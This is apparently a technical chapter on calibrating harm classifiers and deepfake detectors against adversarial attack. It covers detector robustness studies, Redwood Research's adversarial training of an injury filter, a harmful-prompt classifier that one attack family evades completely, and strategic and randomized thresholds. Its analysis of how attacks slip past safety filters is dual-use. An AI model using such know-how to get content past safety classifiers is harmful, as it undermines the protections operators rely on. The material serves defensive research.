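In this example, doubling the attack's strength doubles the fall in score. When that is true, a single weak attack is enough to predict the outcome of stronger ones. Dividing a request's margin by the fall in its score at strength 1 gives the attack strength it can withstand, which is 7.5 for A, 3 for B and C, and 1.7 for D.

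A measured fall is only a lower bound on the reach, so the measured survival share is an upper bound on the true share. Testing more requests makes the estimate more precise for the attack in use, but showing that the reach is larger requires a better attack.

### Detectors of AI-generated political video

Cakiroglu and colleagues measured how far attacks move the score on 10,800 generated clips of invented politicians and 2,632 real clips of speeches, briefings, legislatures and protests. The generated clips stand in for harmful content here, and a higher score means a clip is more likely to be generated. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of the real clips. They defined attack strength as the most that any pixel could change, which was 1, 2 or 4 gray levels on a scale from 0 to 255.

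They tested six published detectors, trained on general video, not political clips. One is a linear probe on CLIP, a widely used image encoder (a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers). STREAM reads the compressed video stream, and MV-MobileNet reads only the motion data in it. They also put linear probes on R4 and Δ-CLIP, two versions of CLIP whose developers had trained them to resist small alterations. Tau-Anchor, their own detector, builds on Δ-CLIP.

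| Detector | Fakes caught, no attack | At 1 level | At 2 | At 4 | Real clips flagged at 1 level | At 2 | At 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on CLIP | 36.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| STREAM | 30.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MV-MobileNet | 8.6% | 4.5% | 4.3% | 3.5% | 34.8% | 49.3% | 56.5% |
| Probe on R4 | 39.4% | 33.9% | 28.9% | 23.9% | 21.7% | 30.4% | 62.3% |
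| Probe on Δ-CLIP | 18.2% | 13.5% | 13.0% | 9.9% | 4.6% | 4.6% | 10.1% |
| Tau-Anchor | 77.9% | 73.1% | 66.8% | 58.5% | 12.4% | 14.1% | 22.2% |

The published detectors were weak even without an attack. Their thresholds from training were set to flag 5% of real clips, but they flagged 10.6% to 15.1% of the real political ones. Thresholds chosen on one source of data again failed to keep their false-alarm rate on another.

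An attack of 1 gray level, the smallest possible change, made four of the six detectors miss every fake, and the other two caught only 1.8% and 4.5%. For a typical fake that STREAM had flagged, the margin was about 0.08 times the distance this attack could move the score. To keep that fake flagged, an operator would have needed a buffer more than eleven times as wide as its margin.

The reach grew almost in proportion to the strength. For the detectors built on Δ-CLIP, the median reach at 4 gray levels was 3.8 to 4.4 times the reach at 1. Cakiroglu and colleagues could therefore predict which clips would change their label at 4 gray levels by multiplying each clip's reach at 1 by four. The predicted share of clips that would change label was within 11 percentage points of the measured share. For Tau-Anchor, the predicted loss was 25% of the attacked fakes and the measured loss was 24%.

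An operator with a similar classifier could use this regularity to avoid much of the testing. But it was observed for small changes to pixels, and no theorem guarantees it. Nothing comparable is known for text, where a rewording can change the score abruptly, so tests of a text classifier should include attacks as strong as those expected in use.

The study also shows how a weak attack can make a detector look better than it is. It measured Tau-Anchor's reach on a general video benchmark with a relatively short attack, then used that measurement to predict which fakes would survive at 8 gray levels. The prediction was right for 82.1% of the clips. Every error was a clip that was predicted to survive but did not, because the short attack had underestimated the reach.

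The reach is harder to measure for detectors that use motion data, because a common type of test attack makes little progress against them and would make the reach look small. Cakiroglu and colleagues added attacks suited to these detectors and counted a clip as lost if any attack succeeded. They also had a mathematical reason to doubt that the reach was small. A video codec stores motion by matching each block of pixels to the most similar block in the previous frame. Changing every pixel by up to ε can alter the measured difference between two blocks by at most 2ε, so the match is certain to stay the same only if it is closer than the second-best match by more than 4ε. With ε set to 1 gray level, only 5% to 11% of blocks met this condition.

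Stronger tests barely changed the results for Tau-Anchor. Further attacks defeated only one of 196 fakes that the main attack had not, although the team ran one of these attacks on just 20 clips in each direction. This is decent evidence that the measured reach is close to the true one for small pixel changes, but it is weak evidence about other ways of altering a video.

### Attacks that make real footage look fake

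An attacker may also want the system to flag harmless content, for example to discredit a genuine recording of a politician. At 1 gray level, four of the six published detectors flagged at least 98.6% of the real clips that Cakiroglu and colleagues attacked in this way, and the other two flagged 34.8% and 76.8%. Testing only attacks that hide fakes would not have revealed this failure.

Tau-Anchor's false-alarm rate rose from 8% before the attack to 14% at 2 gray levels. It started above 5% because the attacked sample had a larger share of legislature clips, where false alarms are most common. The probe on Δ-CLIP did better, flagging 10.1% of real clips at 4 gray levels, but a detector that seldom flags anything is hard to push into false alarms, and at that threshold the probe caught only 18.2% of the fakes before any attack.

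A buffer makes this kind of attack easier because it moves the threshold closer to the scores of harmless content. In the worked example, suppose someone can raise the scores of harmless requests by 1. With the threshold at the learned boundary of 2, this increases the share of those requests that are blocked from 2.3% to 15.9%. With a buffer of 1, which lowers the threshold to 1, the share rises from 15.9% to 50%. Chatbot users have little reason to get their own requests blocked, so this attack matters mainly where one person can alter material that another depends on, such as news footage.

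### Training for margin at the deployed threshold

Tau-Anchor tries to reduce the reach through its encoder and to widen the margins of the fakes nearest the threshold. Cakiroglu and colleagues retrained only the last four of the encoder's 32 blocks of layers, so that most of its earlier training against alterations stayed intact. They used fakes altered to look real, real clips altered to look fake, and unaltered clips of both kinds.

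To widen the margins, they added a penalty for each attacked fake:

penalty = γ × ln(1 + exp((κ − m) / κ)).

Here m is the fake's margin after the attack, κ is the margin that training aims for, and γ is the weight of the penalty. A fake at the threshold has a penalty of 1.31γ, one with the target margin has 0.69γ, and one with three times that margin has 0.13γ. Training therefore concentrates on the fakes that an attack has pushed below the threshold or left just above it. The threshold moves as the scores change, so the program keeps re-estimating it as the score that 5% of the real training clips exceed.

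Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, does not depend on where the operator will set the threshold. Its gradient with respect to an attacked fake's score has magnitude 1 / (1 + exp(z)), where z is the score in logits, measured from the learned boundary. The magnitude is 0.5 at the boundary but only about 0.05 at a score of 3. If the deployed threshold is at 3, training does little to raise the scores of attacked fakes near the threshold, where an increase matters most.

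The encoder made the larger difference. On the general benchmark, probes on CLIP and Δ-CLIP gave the fakes they flagged nearly the same median margin, 0.019 and 0.022 in representation space. An attack of 1 gray level had a median reach of 0.296 against CLIP and 0.0022 against Δ-CLIP, about 132 times smaller. An attack would therefore need only 0.06 gray levels to get a typical flagged fake past the CLIP probe, but 10.7 to get one past the Δ-CLIP probe. Δ-CLIP is also a larger network, so its training against alterations may not account for all of the difference.

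Retraining the last blocks mainly improved accuracy. With no attack, the probe on Δ-CLIP caught 18.2% of the fakes among the political clips, and retraining raised that to 77.9%. Without that gain, Tau-Anchor would have been hard to fool but would have missed most of these fakes.

The margin penalty had a smaller effect, and only on the most vulnerable fakes. Cakiroglu and colleagues trained a version without it and compared the two versions on 108 fakes that both had flagged. Without the penalty, the share still flagged after an attack of 4 gray levels was 9.3 percentage points lower. The most vulnerable tenth of the fakes withstood at most 1.9 gray levels without the penalty and 3.0 with it, while the median was nearly the same, at 7.6 and 7.7. This is expected of a penalty aimed at clips near the threshold. When they repeated the training, each of three runs with the penalty kept more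 attacked fakes flagged at 4 gray levels than any of three runs without it.

A detector with the same encoder but ordinary training on attacked clips did about as well as Tau-Anchor at 1 and 2 gray levels. At 4 gray levels, it lost 10.6 percentage points more of the fakes that both detectors flagged. Tau-Anchor's lead also depends on its training data. When trained on an older collection of generated videos, it ranked fakes above real political clips only about as well as STREAM did, and some variants without the full recipe did better.

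### Setting the threshold from attacked samples

Once the operator has attacked the test cases, they can set the threshold by sorting the attacked scores and applying the same rule as for clean ones. They don't need to estimate how far attacks typically move the score and subtract that amount. In the worked example, a threshold of 1.67 misses 1% of unaltered harmful requests and blocks 4.7% of harmless ones. If an attack lowers every harmful score by 1, the threshold must drop to 0.67 to miss only 1% of the attacked requests, and it then blocks 25% of harmless ones.

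This method also accounts for attacks that lower some scores more than others. In the earlier example, where the attack lowers half of the harmful scores by 2 and leaves the rest unchanged, the threshold has to drop to −0.05 to keep the miss rate at 1%, and the system then blocks 52% of harmless requests. An operator who instead subtracted the average fall of 1 from the clean threshold would miss 4.6% of the attacked requests.

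In *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication*, Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) set a clean and an attacked threshold for a system that certifies images as authentic. The system withholds the certificate if any of a set of known image generators can reproduce the image faithfully, because the image might then be generated. Its score runs in the opposite direction from a harm score. A high score means that the generators failed to reproduce the image, so the dangerous error is a generated image that scores too high, and a stricter threshold is a higher one.

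The clean threshold for each generator is the score that only 1% of its unaltered images exceed, which was 0.0365 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The team then attacked the same images, changing each pixel by up to 8 gray levels, and the score that only 1% exceeded rose to 0.038, which became the stricter threshold. For the threshold to rise by 0.0015, some images' scores must have risen by at least that much. In a separate test with one prompt, the highest-scoring of 100 generated images gained only 0.0006, reaching 0.0154, far below both thresholds.

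If people attack new images from the same generator in the same way, the stricter threshold should let at most about 1% of them obtain a certificate. This is because the new attacked images then come from the same source as the attacked test images, as calibration requires. The limit does not cover stronger attacks or different kinds of alteration. Hashmi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can list every possible edit, such as merging two images or taking a screenshot, and that each new kind needs its own calibration samples. The limit also does not cover images from private generators, because the system cannot test whether those generators could have produced an image.

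The calibration set had only 200 images from each of five generators, which adds some uncertainty. If a generator's threshold rests on those 200 images alone, even a threshold above all their scores would support a 1% limit with just 87% confidence. An operator can easily generate more images, but can't as easily get more realistic requests for help with a pathogen.

Despite these limits, the stricter threshold offered some protection against alterations other than the attack used to set it. The team tried 24 common alterations, including crops, compression and text overlays. Only heavy random noise took generated images past the clean threshold, and its score of 0.0366 was still below the stricter one. By contrast, attacks of up to 8 gray levels reduced the accuracy of each of twenty existing detectors to 1.75% or less.

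In this case, the stricter threshold would also reduce the number of certificates by only about a tenth. Among 3,000 images from Reddit whose origin the team had not verified, 61 scored above the clean threshold and 55 scored above the stricter threshold of 0.038. The clean threshold had already excluded 98% of the images.

### When one family of attacks scores much lower

A threshold calibrated on one family of attacks can miss another family entirely. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) tested a small classifier of harmful prompts against three families, with a default threshold of 0.25. The classifier caught all 160 prompts from two of the families, whose average scores were 0.79 and 0.63, but none of the 60 prompts from the third, whose average score was 0.05.

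Ahmed and colleagues had to lower the threshold to 0.03 to catch all 60. The classifier caught 75% of them at 0.04, 33% at 0.06, and none at 0.07, so an operator who had cut the threshold from 0.25 to 0.07 would have gained no protection against this family. Detection rose this sharply between 0.07 and 0.03 because the scores lay so close together.

The exact figures are not very reliable. *Reflex-Guard* also puts most of this family's scores between 0.019 and 0.023, so a threshold of 0.03 would miss those prompts. The claim that this threshold causes no false alarms is doubtful too. The paper reports that none of 2,000 harmless prompts scored above 0.027, but its precision of 95.2% at the default threshold implies roughly a hundred false alarms on a test set of that size. Even if the classifier caught all 60 prompts, its true miss rate for similar ones could be as high as 4.9%, at 95% confidence.

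When an operator pools several families of attacks into one calibration set, the threshold depends on how many samples each family contributes. If the hardest family makes up less than 1% of the pool, a threshold that misses 1% of the pool could miss that family entirely, and attackers can then use only that family. The operator should calibrate on each known family separately and use the strictest resulting threshold, or accept a known weakness to the hardest family.

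Ahmed and colleagues suggest applying the threshold of 0.03 only to prompts that show features typical of the low-scoring family, which spares most harmless prompts the stricter threshold. This works only as long as the system can recognize the family, and an attacker who removes those features faces the threshold of 0.25 again.

### Whether a wide clean margin predicts survival

A wide margin on the unaltered input is useful evidence of robustness within one classifier if attacks move most scores by similar amounts, but it is poor evidence for comparing classifiers. When Cakiroglu and colleagues retrained the last blocks of Δ-CLIP to make Tau-Anchor, the median margin on the general benchmark rose about twelvefold, from 0.022 to 0.268. But the median distance the attack could move the score at 1 gray level also rose about tenfold, from 0.0022 to 0.0234. Typical fakes could therefore withstand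 about 10 gray levels both before and after the retraining, although the margins alone would have suggested a great improvement in robustness.

The margin divided by the measured reach is a much better guide, but an operator can calculate it only for test cases, where the original input is available. In deployment, the classifier receives only the altered version. Request D in the opening table scored 4.0 before any attack and −0.8 after the strongest one, and −0.8 is an ordinary score for a harmless request.

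Two studies of decision models, which choose from a fixed list of answers and give each a probability, found that a model's confidence does not reliably show whether an attack has changed its decision. *One Word Opens the Gate* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) found that on one screening task, the share of decisions that attacks reversed fell from 55% to 0% as the margin before the attack grew. Across three tasks, however, the reversed decisions were on average as confident as the correct ones they replaced. *JevBreak* (Birur, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested seven decision models and found that neither accuracy nor confidence reliably showed how vulnerable a model was, and that a confidence threshold did not reliably screen out attacks.

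## Moving the threshold compared with retraining the classifier

An operator who has measured how far attacks move the score can either lower the threshold, which blocks more harmless requests, or retrain the classifier. Retraining takes longer and may not work, but when it does, it can reduce misses without blocking more harmless requests.

### The price of a buffer

Suppose the operator in the worked example allows a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1%. The threshold is then 3.09, and the system misses 18% of harmful requests. If attackers can lower every harmful score by 1, the miss rate rises to 54%. To bring it back to 18%, the operator has to lower the threshold by 1, which raises the false-alarm rate to 1.8%.

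| Reach of the attack | Miss rate at a threshold of 3.09 | Threshold that restores an 18% miss rate | False-alarm rate at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 3.09 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 54% | 2.09 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 86% | 1.09 | 14% |

In a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, a buffer of 1 against the weaker attack catches 35 more harmful requests and causes about 17,300 more false alarms, or roughly 490 for each extra catch. A buffer of 2 against the stronger attack causes roughly 2,000 false alarms for each extra catch, because the threshold moves into a range where harmless requests' scores are more concentrated.

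These numbers of false alarms per extra catch assume that everyone with a harmful request alters it. If only one in ten does and the reach is 1, a buffer of 1 catches 17 more harmful requests, with about 1,000 false alarms for each. Most of the 17 are unaltered requests that the original threshold let through.

Restoring the old miss rate isn't always worth the extra false alarms. A false-alarm budget of 0.1% suits an operator who considers a miss about 128 times as bad as a false alarm. If an attack lowers every harmful score by 1, this operator's best threshold falls only from 3.09 to 2.95, and the system still misses 48% of harmful requests. If the attack lowers the scores by 2, the best threshold rises to 3.18, because too few of the requests that score near 3.09 are now harmful to justify blocking them. An operator who considers a miss 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm should lower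 the threshold by half as much as the attack lowers the scores, from 2.00 to 1.50 for the weaker attack and to 1.00 for the stronger one.

### Comparing defences at the same false-alarm rate

Retraining can reduce the reach of an attack, or it can move the scores of harmful and harmless requests further apart. The next table shows the effect each would have in the worked example. The harmless scores are the same for every classifier in the table, so a threshold of 3.09 always gives a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

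| Classifier | Miss rate without an attack | Under the weaker attack | Under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 54% | 86% |
| Retrained, reach halved | 18% | 34% | 54% |
| Retrained, average harmful score raised from 4 to 5 | 2.8% | 18% | 54% |

Neither kind of retraining fully offsets the stronger attack, so the operator may want a buffer as well. Using a buffer to restore a miss rate of 18% under the stronger attack would result in a false-alarm rate of 1.8% with either retrained classifier, compared with 14% with the original.

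Comparing the classifier before and after retraining at the same threshold can be misleading. Suppose retraining only adds 1 to every score, for harmful and harmless inputs alike. This has the same effect as lowering the threshold by 1, so the classifier is no more robust than before. Yet at a threshold of 3.09, the miss rate under the weaker attack falls from 54% to 18%, while the false-alarm rate rises from 0.1% to 1.8%.

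Looking only at the reach is also misleading. If retraining halves the reach of the weaker attack but lowers the average harmful score from 4 to 3.5, the miss rate stays at 54% under that attack and rises from 18% to 34% without an attack.

A fair test compares classifiers at the same false-alarm rate. The operator uses held-out harmless requests to choose a threshold for each classifier, runs a new attack against each one, and compares the miss rates. The false-alarm rate should be the one planned for deployment, because a classifier that does better at 0.1% may do worse at 1%.

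### Redwood Research's injury filter

In August 2021, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, began a project that combined a very strict threshold with retraining. The aim was to build a language model that continues stories without ever describing an injury, while losing little quality (Shlegeris, 2021, *Redwood Research's current project*). An injury stood in for a catastrophic action by a future AI system. The results appeared the next year in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022).

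The system's generator took three sentences of fan fiction and proposed a fourth, and its classifier estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury. If that probability was too high, the generator tried again, up to 100 times.

To choose the threshold, Ziegler and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of continuations. From the answers, they estimated how often people would prefer the filtered system's continuation to an unfiltered one, counting a tie as half. A rate of 50% meant no loss of quality. They chose the lowest threshold at which the 95% confidence interval for this rate stayed above 48%. In effect, they limited the loss of quality rather than the rate of false alarms.

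The resulting thresholds were between 0.17% and 0.21%, which leaves a large buffer below the learned boundary of 50%. A score of 0.18% is 6.3 below that boundary in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds). The team also made the classifier more cautious by treating as harmful every training example that a labeller had marked "unsure".

Redwood then retrained the classifier in three rounds of adversarial training, in which people search for inputs the classifier misclassifies and engineers add them to its training data. The rounds replaced 18,910 ordinary examples with adversarial ones, so the training sets before and after were the same size.

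| | Before adversarial training | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.174% | 0.18% |
| Injurious test cases missed | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless test cases rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Preference for filtered text | 49.3% | 49.4% |
| Average time to find a failure, with special software | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure, without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

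The classifiers from the intermediate rounds missed 2 or 3 of the 2,447 injurious test cases. With two misses, we can be 95% confident that the true miss rate on such text is below 0.26%. Ziegler and colleagues estimated that the filtered system, even before adversarial training, would describe an injury in about one of every 33,000 sentences on ordinary prompts. Yet testers with the special software needed 13 minutes on average to find text that fooled the same classifier.

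The doubling from 13 to 26 minutes comes from a reasonably fair comparison. The false-alarm rates were nearly equal, and the testers attacked each classifier from scratch without knowing which one they had. Reusing the attacks found against the first classifier would have biased the result, because testers could submit only text that the classifier accepted, so the first classifier had necessarily missed all of those attacks.

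But the time to find a failure measures how much effort an attacker needs, not whether the attacker can succeed. The testers still succeeded against the retrained classifier, and an attacker who wants help with something dangerous can easily spend another 13 minutes.

### What Redwood corrected

Later in 2022, the team said that its first announcement had been too positive. Adversarial training had not reduced failures on randomly chosen text. The filtered system's estimated failure rate was 0.0030% before this training and 0.0022% after, but with so few misses the difference could easily be chance. Ziegler and colleagues also found no meaningful difference between the classifiers on ordinary text across a wide range of other thresholds so, in the terms of the worked example, retraining had not moved the two groups apart.

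Flagrant failures also remained. After about 40 minutes of searching, a team member found a passage in which a character plainly dies, yet the retrained classifier scored it 0.10%. That score is 6.9 below the learned boundary in log-odds, so even a buffer of 6.3 did not catch the passage.

The classifier had learned little from the attacks. At a threshold of 50%, it would have accepted more than 99% of the held-out examples that testers had written with the software, although about two-thirds of them were injurious. Any protection it gave against such text depended on the very low threshold. The team suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognizing telltale signs of the attacks it was trained on, which would not help against other kinds of attack.

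The examples were part of the problem. Redwood had asked testers to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they mostly wrote borderline cases. Labellers disagreed about 10.2% of the attack examples, compared with 0.4% of ordinary ones. The team concluded that it should have rewarded testers for flagrant failures and retrained the classifier more often. It thought a larger model and better examples might have worked better, so it didn't regard the project as proof that adversarial training cannot work.

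In an interview with Filan (2022), *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler suggested building the safety margin into the labels. The rules would define a real failure narrowly, and the training data would teach the classifier to reject a wider class of content around it. Mistakes near the edge of the wider class would do no serious harm. Unlike lowering the threshold, retraining on these labels could also raise the scores of content that the classifier had wrongly rated as very safe. However, the classifier would also reject harmless content inside the wider class.

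### Why the strict threshold was affordable

Readers of Redwood's stories hardly noticed that the filter rejected a quarter of harmless text, because the generator could try again. In use, the system's classifiers rejected between 50% and 60% of the proposed sentences. If the classifier rejects half of the sentences for a prompt, ten independent attempts all fail about once in a thousand times.

Retrying worked badly when a scene was already violent. If the classifier rejects 99% of possible continuations, all 100 attempts fail 37% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues list prompts for which all 100 attempts failed, including one that mentions the smell of blood and rotting flesh and another in which a character recalls someone dying in his arms. They counted each case as a loss for the filtered system, but these prompts were too rare to affect the average much.

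Each new attempt also gives the classifier another chance to miss an injury. If every continuation were injurious and the classifier missed 0.08% of them independently, an injurious continuation would get through within 100 attempts about 8% of the time. The estimated failure rate of the whole system therefore gave more weight to prompts whose continuations the classifier often rejected.

A filter on users' requests can't replace a rejected request with another one, because the user wants an answer to that particular request. With a false-alarm rate of 25%, it would refuse 250,000 of every million harmless requests, unless the system had a fallback such as another model. Users could reword refused requests and try again, but attackers could do this too.

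An output classifier on a chatbot is in between. The chatbot can write another answer, but this helps only if a different answer would also be acceptable. A nurse who asks for the maximum safe dose of a drug needs one particular number, and if the classifier flags that number, it will block every correct answer. Ziegler made a similar point when he told Filan that an open-ended story can go in many directions, and that he expected such a strict threshold to significantly reduce performance on tasks with less freedom.

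So Redwood's result is good evidence that an operator can tolerate a very large buffer when many different outputs would work equally well, but it gives no reason to expect the same of a filter on requests.

### Which examples to label

Retraining needs labelled examples, which are expensive. Shlegeris recommended labelling text that the classifier only just accepts. Suppose it accepts anything it rates at least 99% likely to be safe. If it is calibrated, 0.9% of the text rated 99.1% safe is unsafe, compared with 0.1% of the text rated 99.9% safe, so labelling text from the first group finds misses nine times as often.

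Retraining prevents a miss only when it makes the system reject an injurious sentence that it would have accepted. Lowering a sentence's score from 99.1% safe to 98.9% safe does this because the score crosses the threshold. Lowering it from 50% to 0% has no effect on misses, since the system already rejected the sentence.

The case for labelling text rated near 50% is that the classifier learns most from it. A rating of 50% expresses uncertainty about whether a sentence contains an injury, not how severe the injury is. Because both answers are equally likely, the label provides one bit of information. A label for text rated 99.1% safe provides only 0.07 bits on average, because the answer is nearly always "safe". Training on uncertain cases may improve the classifier's accuracy on other text, including text near the threshold.

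Lewis and Gale (1994) used this approach in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*. They labeled the examples with probabilities closest to 0.5, half from just above and half from just below. They set the rule for classifying documents separately, based on the costs of the two kinds of error. On their view, an operator could deploy a threshold of 1% and still label examples near 50%.

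The answer to this disagreement depends on how widely a label affects the classifier's scores. If a label changes the scores of only very similar text, the operator should label text that scores near the deployed threshold, where small changes in score alter decisions. If a label improves the classifier generally, labeling text that scores near 50% may correct more mistakes at the threshold than labeling text that scores near the threshold.

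Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss*, give a theoretical account of labelling examples scored near 50%. A small change to a classifier affects its error rate only by moving examples across the decision boundary, so examples near the boundary show which changes would reduce errors. For classifiers whose training loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), they proved that training on such examples moves the classifier, on average, in a direction that lowers a smoothed version of the error rate. Training on randomly chosen examples lowers the average training loss instead, which can lead to a different classifier.

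The argument extends to a deployed threshold c, the probability of harm at which the system blocks. Under cross-entropy, a harmful example with a score of c pushes the scores up with a strength of 1 − c, while a harmless one with the same score pushes them down with a strength of c. At a threshold of 0.1%, the harmful example pushes 999 times as hard. This matches how the errors should be weighted, because 0.1% is the right threshold when missing a harmful example is 999 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Labelling near the deployed threshold therefore tends to reduce errors at that threshold, weighted by how bad they are, whereas labelling near 50% tends to reduce the unweighted number of errors at 50%. This favours Shlegeris's advice, at least for simple classifiers.

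However, the error rate can have several local minima even when the training loss has only one, and the classifier may settle in a poor one. In an artificial dataset with four clusters, Mussmann and Liang started from two labelled points and then labelled more points near the classifier's boundary. The final error was about 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the starting points, while random labelling gave about 20%. They recommend starting with a larger labelled set.

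Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, observed a serious failure of this kind with real text. They trained classifiers to find hate speech against religious groups, which made up 1.34% of their training comments. The first 100 labelled comments included 50 examples of such hate speech, all directed at Muslims. The program then chose further comments for labelling in batches of 100.

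When the classifier chose the comments it scored closest to 50% for labelling, its final version found only 2% of the test comments that attacked other religions. When it chose the comments least like those already labelled, the final version found 55%, and its F1 was not significantly different from that of the best method. Even random labelling found more of the missing groups than labelling near 50% did. The test set had only 63 such comments, but the team repeated each experiment 25 times, and the gap between 2% and 55% is very large.

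The result depends on the task. When Silcock and Löwe trained classifiers to pick out news topics, almost every method found the topic that was missing from the first examples, and labelling examples with scores near 50% gave some of the best F1 scores. On hate speech, every method had a precision below 0.2, so more than four out of five flagged comments were not in the target class.

They did not test labelling near a stricter threshold, but it probably has a similar weakness. If a classifier was not trained on a kind of harm, it may score that harm at 0.01%, far below both 50% and a threshold of 1%. Labelling examples near either threshold would miss it.

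Redwood's own experience doesn't settle the dispute. Its testers could submit training examples that scored below 5%, but the deployed thresholds were around 0.2%, so the deployed system would already have rejected some of those examples. Redwood also tried training losses that focused on scores near the deployed threshold, and the resulting classifiers behaved much like the others. However, Ziegler and colleagues did not study this rigorously, and Tau-Anchor's margin penalty did help with the most vulnerable fakes.

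Another option is to label text on which several classifiers disagree. Ziegler told Filan that this made better use of labels than Redwood's other selection methods, but that the gain was too small to report in the paper. Shlegeris had pointed out a general limit on such methods. If a second classifier can identify the first one's likely errors, the operator could run both in deployment and get much of the benefit without new labels. Labelling is still worthwhile when running both would cost too much, because retraining can give the first classifier the second's ability to handle those cases.

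An operator with a fixed labelling budget should probably split it between examples that differ from the existing training data and examples that score just below the deployed threshold. The first set can reveal kinds of harm that the classifier has never seen, and the second can then correct the misses that remain. Neither set can be used to choose the new threshold, because the operator picked the examples for their unfamiliarity or their scores.

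## Thresholds when the other side responds to them

The attacks considered so far lowered scores by the same amount wherever the operator put the threshold. Real people change a request only as much as they need to, so the threshold affects what they send. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues pointed out that nearly all data-mining methods assume that the data do not depend on what the data miner does, which is false for spam and fraud. As a result, a classifier could get worse quickly after deployment, and engineers could only keep rebuilding it by hand. Dalvi and colleagues treated classification as a game in which the adversary chooses the best way to alter its messages, and they designed a classifier to do well against that choice. In their spam experiments, it could greatly outperform a classifier trained in the standard way.

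### How far people will move

In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) extended the idea to people who are not necessarily malicious. Earlier work had used zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. They considered these a poor fit for such people, because admitting a good student benefits both the student and the college. In their game, the players are called Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier, and Contestant sees it and can then alter the input at a cost. Jury wants its decision to be correct for the original input. In one of their examples, a school favours children with many books at home, and parents can exploit this by filling an attic with books nobody reads.

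With a single score, the solution is short. Suppose that getting through is worth v to a user and that lowering the score by one unit costs c. If the threshold is τ, a user whose request scores x has to lower it by just over x − τ. This is worth doing when

c × (x − τ) < v, that is, when x < τ + v/c.

Everyone with an original score between τ and τ + v/c therefore moves to just below the threshold, and the system blocks only requests that originally scored τ + v/c or more. An operator who wants to block original scores of T and above should set

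τ = T − v/c.

Hardt and colleagues count acceptance as +1 and rejection as −1, so v is 2 in their model and the best threshold shifts by 2 units of cost.

If everyone adjusts, the shift restores the original error rates exactly. In the worked example, a false-alarm budget of 0.1% gives a T of 3.09. If v/c is 1, the operator sets the threshold at 2.09, and the system still blocks 0.1% of harmless requests and misses 18% of harmful ones. For an attack with a reach of 1, the cost rule gave a smaller shift of half a unit or less because it assumed that harmless users wouldn't change their requests.

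The result also depends on what the score measures. Hardt and colleagues proved it for separable cost functions, which assign a number to each version of an input and define the difficulty of changing one version into another as the difference between their numbers. Changes that leave the number the same take no effort, so a classifier gains nothing by taking them into account, and a threshold on the number does as well as any other rule. For a content-safety classifier, this suggests that the score should depend on the parts of a request that an attacker can't drop without losing the harmful answer, and as little as possible on the wording.

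They tested the method on 7,076 short posts from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assumed that a spammer loses revenue by removing links or phone numbers but can change the number of words at almost no cost. Their classifier beat a standard linear one even when spammers gamed it only slightly and the assumed costs were partly wrong. However, they calculated the spammers' responses from a cost formula, so the experiment doesn't show how real spammers would react.

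There is no agreed measure of how hard it is to change one text into another, and the problem is much harder with general cost functions. Hardt and colleagues proved that finding a nearly optimal classifier is then NP-hard, even when the cost function is an ordinary distance. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that no efficient method can always find even a locally optimal classifier, unless a whole class of local-search problems can be solved efficiently. An operator who only moves a threshold avoids this difficulty by searching over a single number, but without an agreed cost function, v/c is a rough guide to how much people will change their text.

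### Who pays for the shift

The ratio v/c varies between people. Someone determined to get a dangerous answer may try hard, while a student with a harmless question may not realise that rewording it would help. The table shows what happens to harmless requests in the worked example when the operator lowers the threshold from 3.09 to 2.09 to offset attackers with a v/c of 1.

| How far harmless users will lower their scores | Harmless requests blocked |
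|---|---|
| 1, as far as the attackers | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% |
| 0 | 1.8% |

The middle row could describe nurses writing in a second language, who value the answer as much as the attackers do but need twice as much effort to reword their requests.

Users who do adjust spend time and effort on it. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) measures this with social burden, the average effort that people who deserve a favourable decision would need to get one. The measure counts the least effort that would be enough for each person, whether or not they make it, so it requires few assumptions about behaviour. In the worked example, the shift from 3.09 to 2.09 makes the burden on harmless users about 24 times as large, because about 18 times as many requests need rewording and each needs a larger change on average.

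When attackers value an answer highly, the shift blocks too many harmless requests. If v/c is 4, the operator would have to lower the threshold from 3.09 to −0.91, which blocks 82% of harmless requests from users who don't adjust. Making evasion harder or less rewarding may then be better than lowering the threshold further.

### Unpredictable thresholds

An attacker who knows a fixed threshold can stay just below it. *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* (Lisý, Kessl and Pevný, 2014) gives the example of an attacker guessing passwords on a server whose operator investigates any burst of logins above a certain rate, so the attacker guesses slightly more slowly than that. If the limit varies unpredictably, the attacker has to choose between a slow attack that always escapes notice and a fast one that sometimes fails.

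The same can work for content. Suppose 100 attackers use a service that also receives a million harmless requests, scored as in the worked example. The higher a request's score, the more harmful its answer, and the answer's value to the attacker is the score minus 1. A request scoring just below 2 gets a partial answer worth about 1, and a request scoring just below 3 gets a full answer worth about 2. Each unit of value to the attacker does as much damage as 200 false alarms.

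| Threshold | False alarms | Damage, in false alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22,750 | 20,000 | 42,750 |
| 2.45 (best fixed threshold) | 7,140 | 29,000 | 36,140 |
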